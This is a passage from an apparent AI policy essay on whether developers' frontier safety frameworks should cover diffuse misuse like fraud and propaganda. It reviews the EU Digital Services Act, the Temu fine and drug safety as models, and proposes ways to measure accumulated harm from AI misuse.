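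Companies and lawmakers have since dealt with part of this. Google's threshold for manipulation allows small harms to be added up, and California's law does not require a model to be the only cause. But the same law introduced the single-incident test, and OpenAI's legal-compliance framework repeats that wording in its definition of systemic risk. Each developer also still assesses only its own models, so no framework would catch harms that add up across five companies.

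A defender of the frameworks could reply that a total means little unless someone shows that AI caused it. Li and colleagues accept a version of this, saying that an assessment has to name a specific bad outcome and examine how it relates to the use of AI. That is a reason to count carefully, but Kasirzadeh's criticism still holds for any company that doesn't count at all.

Kasirzadeh suggested revising the frameworks with a wider range of experts, writing additional frameworks for the risks they miss, or bringing frameworks under regulation. An additional framework could have its own staff and methods, which would avoid some of the objections to putting fraud on the same list as pathogens.

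A company can also change its usage policy whenever it likes, and nothing in the policy can stop a launch. Companies rewrite their frameworks too, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly announce changes to their usage policies. The main difference is that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change to its framework, and lets the state fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. It is unclear whether this would protect a promise about fraud, since the Act defines a framework in terms of catastrophic risk. If it did, moving fraud into a framework would make quiet changes harder, though the company could still change the rules.

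The power to stop work is more substantial. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in covered its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A usage policy gives nobody a reason to pause training. But a pause is useful only if the company can use the time to fix something. OpenAI could isolate its test systems better, but it is less obvious what it would fix before releasing a model that writes persuasive letters.

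### Open weights

The case for acting before release is strongest for open-weight models, since the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. The main reply comes from Rescorla (2026), an internet security specialist, who points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that capable open models are already widely available and that their users can run and retrain them as they like. One more open model may therefore add little to the harm.

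Retraining also limits what a developer can achieve by checking an open model before release. If users can train away the model's refusals, the developer has to leave the dangerous ability out or keep the weights private. No developer can remove a model's ability to write convincing scam letters without also making it worse at ordinary ones, but the developer of an image model can make abusive pictures harder to produce by leaving sexual images out of the training data.

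The open-weights argument for a release gate is therefore much stronger for image and video models than for text models. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names non-consensual sexual images as a prominent risk that existing frameworks emphasize less.

### Would a longer list weaken the frameworks?

Developers most often object that a framework covering every risk would not protect well against any of them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Meta as saying it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". The Frontier Model Forum compares frameworks with practice in nuclear energy and finance, where companies separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. It says this lets companies match resources to each risk's likelihood and severity.

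The concern is reasonable, since a chief executive who has to approve 40 risk assessments before a launch will probably read none of them closely. Outsiders would also have more to check, and they can't check much now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, few external assessments have examined whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standard audits exist.

The objection supports keeping the list short, but it doesn't show that fraud should be left off. A framework can add fraud without adding everything else, and fraud is not a theoretical risk. Meta put large-scale scams on its own list in the same document.

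### Can developers wait and correct the harm?

Fraud builds up slowly, so a company can leave some of its response until after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places protection against misuse at scale in the stage after release.

Correcting misuse after it appears can work for a model on the company's own servers, if someone is tracking the harm and has the authority to act. But it doesn't undo the harm already done. A bank may refund a scam victim, but a teenager cannot recall a fake nude picture that has spread through a school.

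Even where waiting is sensible, a framework could include a later check. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk under its legal-compliance framework, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so might no longer hold. A sharp rise in fraud could be one such condition. So although the slowness of fraud is a good reason not to delay a launch, it doesn't justify leaving fraud out of the framework entirely.

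### Can a test before release predict diffuse misuse?

OpenAI has argued that monitoring suits influence operations better than testing does. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) offer independent support in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, where they describe capability thresholds as poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights.

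Some of the strongest critics of the focus on catastrophe also give OpenAI an argument for leaving diffuse misuse out of its framework. *Unsafe at any AUC* and Khlaaf and Myers West both hold that people can judge a system's safety only in the context where it is used. A developer testing a general-purpose model before release doesn't yet know most of those contexts. Someone who accepts this view might conclude that diffuse misuse matters a great deal but that a release gate is a bad way to deal with it.

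The reply is that existing frameworks do not predict harm either. Ziosi and colleagues contrast them with American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk, and often leave out how likely an attack is and what else could stop it. A developer that accepts this stand-in for biological weapons can hardly reject a test of how much money an agent takes from simulated victims on the grounds that the test is only a stand-in.

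Fraud is still harder to predict, and companies cannot use laboratory tests to foresee what frauds their customers will commit next year. But they can use tests to find features that make abuse unusually easy, as a simple trial of Grok's image editing would have done.

### Do the useful measures lie elsewhere?

Rescorla argues that policymakers should focus on the effects of misuse, because they cannot reliably prevent it at the model level. He recommends countering voice-cloning fraud with better ways to verify callers, including wider use of a system that lets phone networks authenticate the caller's number. For disinformation, he prefers digital signatures that show where genuine photographs and recordings came from.

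Rescorla acknowledges that these measures have gaps. A scammer can explain a call from a strange number by claiming to have lost their phone. When the draft appeared in July 2026, iPhones did not add the most prominent kind of provenance label to photos, and messaging apps often removed such labels.

Rescorla's discussion of biological and chemical weapons provides a more damaging reply. He reaches much the same conclusion there, that defences will largely have to be physical, such as restricting ingredients and detecting suspicious orders. Yet developers still cover biological weapons in their frameworks, using filters and release gates as one layer of protection and leaving other layers to governments and suppliers. Banks and phone networks may well be the best place to spend the next million dollars on fraud, but that doesn't excuse developers from taking the cheaper measures that only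 they can take.

### Lawful speech

Withholding a model because some people would use it for propaganda also keeps it from everyone who would use it for journalism, satire or an honest campaign. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a narrower restriction, a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, because it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech. That law applied to particular fakes rather than to the tools used to make them.

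Companies, unlike the government, can generally choose what to sell, and they already restrict a lot of lawful speech through usage policies. OpenAI bans the mass production of truthful campaign messages, so people who worry about political speech have little reason to prefer that it leave diffuse misuse to its usage policies.

The objection is much stronger when the state has to approve models. If a regulator had to approve every advanced model, as the proposed MONITOR Act would require, and could refuse one for being too persuasive about politics, an administration could use that power against its critics. This worry hardly applies to fraud or sexual images of children, which the constitutional right to free speech does not protect. That is a good reason to treat political persuasion separately from other diffuse misuse, instead of leaving all diffuse misuse out of the frameworks.

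### Would rivals supply the same help?

If a company holds back its model, scammers may switch to a competitor's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes this as a coordination problem, in which one company's safeguards are less effective if others do not adopt similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful.

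Suppose 1,000 scammers each steal an extra $50,000 a year with the help of a leading model, or $50 million in total. If only one of several companies with equally good models blocks them, nearly all of them switch to another company's model, and the losses barely fall. Each company can therefore truthfully say that acting alone would be almost pointless. But if every leading company blocks them, the scammers have to use open models, and if those are half as useful for scams, the extra losses fall by $25 million a year.

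The same reasoning would undermine the existing rules on cyberattacks and biological weapons, since rivals can help with those too. Comparing each model only with other AI also encourages "risk creep", and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that intolerable risks may gradually come to seem normal.

Competition is a sound reason for a company not to delay a launch unilaterally over fraud, but it is also a reason for lawmakers to adopt a rule that applies to all the leading developers at once.

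## How could a framework measure accumulated harm?

A rule about accumulated harm needs a way to add it up, and the developers' safety frameworks don't provide one. Regulators in other fields already measure harm that builds up in small amounts, such as harm from online platforms and medicines.

### Europe's rules for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design of their service or from how people use it. The text published by the Council of the EU names four groups of risks:

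- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including consumer protection
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, children and people's well-being, as well as gender-based violence

Together these categories cover most diffuse misuse. For instance, an influence operation could harm elections, and a fraudulent advertisement is usually illegal content. Companies must also consider deliberate manipulation of their service, including fake accounts and automated abuse.

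The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before adding a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, such as redesigning a feature or labelling deepfakes. Independent auditors check each company every year at the company's expense, and the company must publish the results, though it may leave out confidential information.

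The Act does not require harm to come from a single incident, so a platform cannot dismiss thousands of small harms just because each one is small. But it sets no figure for how much harm is too much. *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (European Commission, 2024) gives further guidance on elections.

The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviewed elections in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025 and found a "sobering picture". It notes that the system relies on platforms to assess themselves and on outsiders, such as researchers, to add what the platforms leave out.

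### Is ChatGPT covered?

The EU's Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT's search function, but it is unclear whether it covers the rest of ChatGPT. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. In *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, Hajdari (2026) called this a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

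ChatGPT's designation under the DSA rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search each month. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users and that many conversations never search the web. They argue that the chat function could still count as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 requires a company to assess. This matters for fraud because a scammer can have ChatGPT write a letter without using web search.

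No other standalone chatbot was on the European Commission's list of designated services in November 2026. AI features can also come under the Act as part of a larger service, and the Commission is investigating Grok on that basis, through X. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT would have been treated differently if it had been built into a social network (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*).

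### The Temu fine

In May 2026, the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for measuring small harms badly. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had assessed the risk of illegal products mainly with general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and had seriously underestimated how often shoppers would come across such products.

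An independent organisation had bought and tested goods from Temu for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could choke a child. According to *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems.

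Two parts of this case would transfer well to AI. The test purchases gave the Commission evidence that did not depend on Temu's own records, and testers posing as scammers could gather similar evidence about a chatbot. The Commission also fined Temu for a poor assessment rather than for exceeding a limit on harm, so it did not have to decide what number of dangerous toys was unacceptable.

### Drug safety after approval

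Drug regulators can reverse an approval when small harms add up. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand people, which is too few to reveal rare side effects. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports once a drug is on sale. In the United States, manufacturers have 15 days to report side effects that are both serious and unexpected.

The painkiller Vioxx shows why reports alone are not enough. Merck began selling it in 1999, mostly to people with arthritis. Many of them were old enough to be at risk of a heart attack anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one could not tell whether Vioxx had caused it.

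The clearest evidence came from a trial of about 2,600 people meant to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Each year, about 1.5 in 100 people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with about 0.8 in 100 taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

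Fraud is common without AI, just as heart attacks are common without any particular drug, and a victim of either usually cannot tell whether the product made the difference. Even a complete count of victims' reports therefore cannot measure the harm that AI added. Measuring it requires a comparison with similar people, or similar criminals, who did not use the product. Researchers can't randomly give some criminals a chatbot, so AI regulators would have to rely on weaker comparisons than drug regulators do.

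### What researchers have proposed

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe harm may be, as a more direct alternative to capability thresholds. For example, a threshold might allow a model to add at most Y percentage points to the chance that criminals cause X amount of economic damage.

Other industries already use risk thresholds, as American aviation does for dangerous failures, but Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. They also suggest that risk thresholds may be especially justified where a single event causes large-scale harm, so their paper only partly supports a threshold for accumulated fraud.

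Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) say in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that thresholds should account for small harms that compound. One of their case studies covers misinformation, which they define as false information that people or models spread without intending to deceive, so it includes a chatbot's mistakes but not propaganda.

The case study separates how often a model produces false information from how much harm results, which depends on where people use the model and how far its mistakes spread. A wrong answer about house plants matters less than one about medicine, so Raman and colleagues recommend stricter limits for riskier uses.

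Raman and colleagues propose a threshold that is less suited to accumulated harm, because it applies to misinformation that causes "immediate severe harms" that could worsen if it spreads faster, such as false information about vaccines during a pandemic. A slow loss of trust in elections would not meet that condition, even though the paper lists such effects among its concerns. The paper also sketches a threshold for deliberate misuse, based on how far misinformation spreads and how many people engage with it, but leaves both percentages blank.

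### Four possible designs

A framework could measure accumulated harm in several ways. The table shows what each design would measure and who has the necessary data.

| Design | What it measures | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly total | Losses over 12 months that would not have happened without AI | Police and banks know about losses, and developers know about use. Nobody directly observes what would have happened without AI |
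| Misuse rate | Harmful uses per million conversations | The developer |
| Lower tier | Whether harm is significant, even if it is not severe | The same organisations as for the total or the rate |
| Release trigger | Whether misuse has grown since release | Mostly the developer, with warnings from banks, police and social networks |

### A yearly total

A framework could add up all the harm that occurs in 12 months, rather than counting only the harm from a single incident, as California's definition does. The few American bills without a single-incident test would have allowed something similar. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months as a possible period for AI because it matches the business cycle.

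The calculation resembles one the FDA uses for medical devices. According to Raman and colleagues, the agency considers how likely a device is to fail, how likely a failure is to harm the patient and how many patients are exposed. For fraud, a regulator could start with total losses and narrow them down to the harm one developer's models added. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
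|---|---|---|
| Total fraud losses in a year | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Share involving AI | 30% | 60% |
| Share of those losses that would not have happened without AI | 20% | 40% |
| Share of that traceable to one developer's models | 25% | 25% |
| **Harm attributed to the developer** | **$0.3 billion** | **$1.2 billion** |

The lower estimate is well under a $1 billion threshold, and the higher one is over it. The higher estimate is four times as large because two of the inputs are doubled, although nothing about the developer differs between the two columns.

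The share of losses involving AI and the counterfactual share are also the inputs people know least about. Police and banks can estimate total losses reasonably well, and developers could work out their own share if they pooled their records. But the FBI's AI label depends on victims noticing that AI was used, and experiments on counterfactual harm have mostly measured clicks and small favours rather than stolen savings. If the AI share is between 10% and 80% and the counterfactual share is between 5% and 50%, the developer's total could be anywhere from $25 million to $2 billion.

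A company that wanted to stay under the threshold could choose the lower figures and defend each of them. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to encourage such low estimates. One of their remedies is to split the estimate into steps and give each step to a different assessor, which would be easy here. Someone who estimated only the share of fraud involving AI would not know whether their answer would put a particular company over the threshold.

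Splitting the total among developers creates another problem. In the lower estimate, AI added $1.2 billion of fraud. If four developers were each responsible for a quarter of it, none would reach $1 billion, although together they would exceed it.

American space regulators similarly used to set separate limits for rocket launches, of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million. A regulator could likewise set one limit for all AI fraud and divide it among developers. If the limit were $1 billion, split equally among four developers, each would be allowed $250 million, and each would be over its share.

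The result also depends on the baseline. The calculation compares the current world with one without AI. If a regulator instead compared it with a world without this one developer, the harm attributed to the developer might be close to zero, because many scammers would have used a rival's model. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead every company to behave recklessly.

Because of these uncertainties, a yearly total alone is too weak to justify blocking a release. Publishing it as an estimate with a range could still be useful, because it would show which inputs most need better research.

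### A ceiling on the misuse rate

A misuse rate is easier to estimate because the developer has most of the data. It would examine a sample of conversations, count those in which the model gave real help with fraud or another banned use, and keep the rate below a ceiling, such as 20 per million conversations. The developer would have to count misuse as successful whenever the model gave that help, since it rarely learns whether a victim paid.

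Measuring the rate of a rare event requires a large sample. If the true rate were 20 per million, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain two cases on average, and about one such sample in seven would contain none. Even in a sample of a million, the count would typically differ from the expected 20 by four or five. Developers could have people check the conversations that automated classifiers flag, but they would also need to check some unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases the classifiers miss.

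Harm can also grow while the misuse rate falls. A model with a billion conversations a month and a misuse rate of 20 per million would have 20,000 harmful conversations. If the rate halved while use tripled, the number would rise to 30,000. A company could also lower its rate without stopping any misuse by adding the model to a popular product that generates millions of harmless conversations.

The conversation is a poor unit for measuring harm done with AI agents, because one set of instructions could in principle start a large campaign. The fake dating service that ran on Claude, for example, reached at least 25,000 people, and a single conversation with an agent could start a campaign of that size. For agents, a ceiling would work better if it counted the people contacted or the money requested. A framework would also need to publish the number of harmful uses as well as the rate.

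### A lower tier

Many industries use two thresholds instead of one. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A common British rule requires operators whose risk falls between two such limits to reduce it unless the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

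An AI framework could treat fraud the same way. Google DeepMind already has a lower tier for significant harm, though not for manipulation. Suppose the lower limit for fraud losses were $100 million a year and the upper limit $1 billion. A developer whose model caused losses between the two could keep it on the market but would have to adopt any safeguard that was clearly worth its cost. If stricter checks on new accounts cost $5 million and prevented $40 million of fraud, the developer would have to introduce them.

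This would make the uncertain inputs matter less. In the worked example, the developer would have to act whether its total was $0.3 billion or $1.2 billion, and only how strictly it had to respond would depend on which figure was right. Raman and colleagues likewise say that some thresholds should lead to better risk management instead of an immediate halt.

The main weakness is that companies would argue over what counts as disproportionate. Critics of the British rule have called it vague. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing a list of safeguards it expects every large developer to have and requiring companies to explain any they leave out.

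### A trigger that reopens a release

A release trigger would apply the lesson of Vioxx most directly. A developer would record how much misuse it expects when it releases a model. If monitoring later showed much more, the people who approved the release would have to reconsider it. They might restrict one feature, limit new accounts or withdraw the model.

Unlike a yearly total, a trigger does not need an exact count. Suppose a developer detects a quarter of all misuse and confirms 500 cases a month. After it adds a voice-cloning feature, it confirms 1,500. The real number has risen from 2,000 to 6,000, and the developer can see that misuse has tripled even if it doesn't know what share it detects.

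This works only while the detection rate stays the same. If the company improves its monitoring and finds half of all misuse instead of a quarter, its count will double even if criminals' behavior hasn't changed. A gang that learns to avoid the filters would lower the count, and the trigger might never go off.

Slow growth in misuse can also go unnoticed. If a company compares each month only with the one before, misuse could grow by 5% a month without causing concern and still be about 80% higher after a year. The company should therefore compare each month with the level at release.

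The framework would also have to require someone to respond. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might be able to veto the decision. Without such a requirement, a trigger would add little to the monitoring that trust and safety teams already do. For open-weight models, a trigger could prevent only the next release.

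### When a developer looks harder

Any rule based on detected misuse can punish the companies that are best at detecting it. Suppose two developers each have 10,000 scammers among their customers, and one finds 2,000 of them while the other finds 8,000. The second company protects the public better, but its misuse figure is four times as high. If a high figure could delay its next model, its executives would have a reason to cut the investigations budget.

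Raman and colleagues warn against discouraging good-faith efforts to measure small increases in a model's capabilities, and the same concern applies here. One solution is to estimate how many scammers each company misses. A regulator could hire testers to run 200 staged scams on each service from accounts the companies can't identify. If the first company caught 40 and the second caught 160, their detection rates would be about 20% and 80%. Dividing the number of scammers each company found by its detection rate gives an estimate of 10,000 scammers on each service.

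The estimate would still be rough. With only 200 staged scams, the first company's true total could plausibly be from about 8,000 to 14,000. The estimate would also be too low if real criminals hid better than the testers did. But it would remove most of the benefit a company gets from not looking for scams. OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, so a regulator would probably need legal authority to run such tests without warning the company.

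Regulators could also follow the Temu case and penalise poor measurement instead of high numbers. A developer that reported a lot of misuse and explained how it counted would meet its duty, while one that reported very little without checking would not. Drug regulators already treat reporting as a duty separate from the safety of the drug. But a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that reporting systems typically miss more than 90% of side effects, so a duty to report also needs independent checks.

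### Privacy

Measuring misuse would intrude on privacy more than ordinary monitoring, because the company would also have to read some unflagged conversations by people it has no reason to suspect. Staged scams avoid this problem because the testers write both the requests and the messages.

Developers could also start from crimes that police have confirmed. Police might give each developer the messages from 1,000 scams and ask whether its models had written them. The company could search its records for matching text without anyone reading unrelated conversations. The results would help estimate two inputs to the yearly total, the share of scams involving AI and the share traceable to each developer. The search would miss messages that scammers had rewritten, and it would work only if companies kept their customers' conversations long enough for police to find the victims.

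Outside researchers will soon have some access to OpenAI's data under the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks and to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That right is much less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private.
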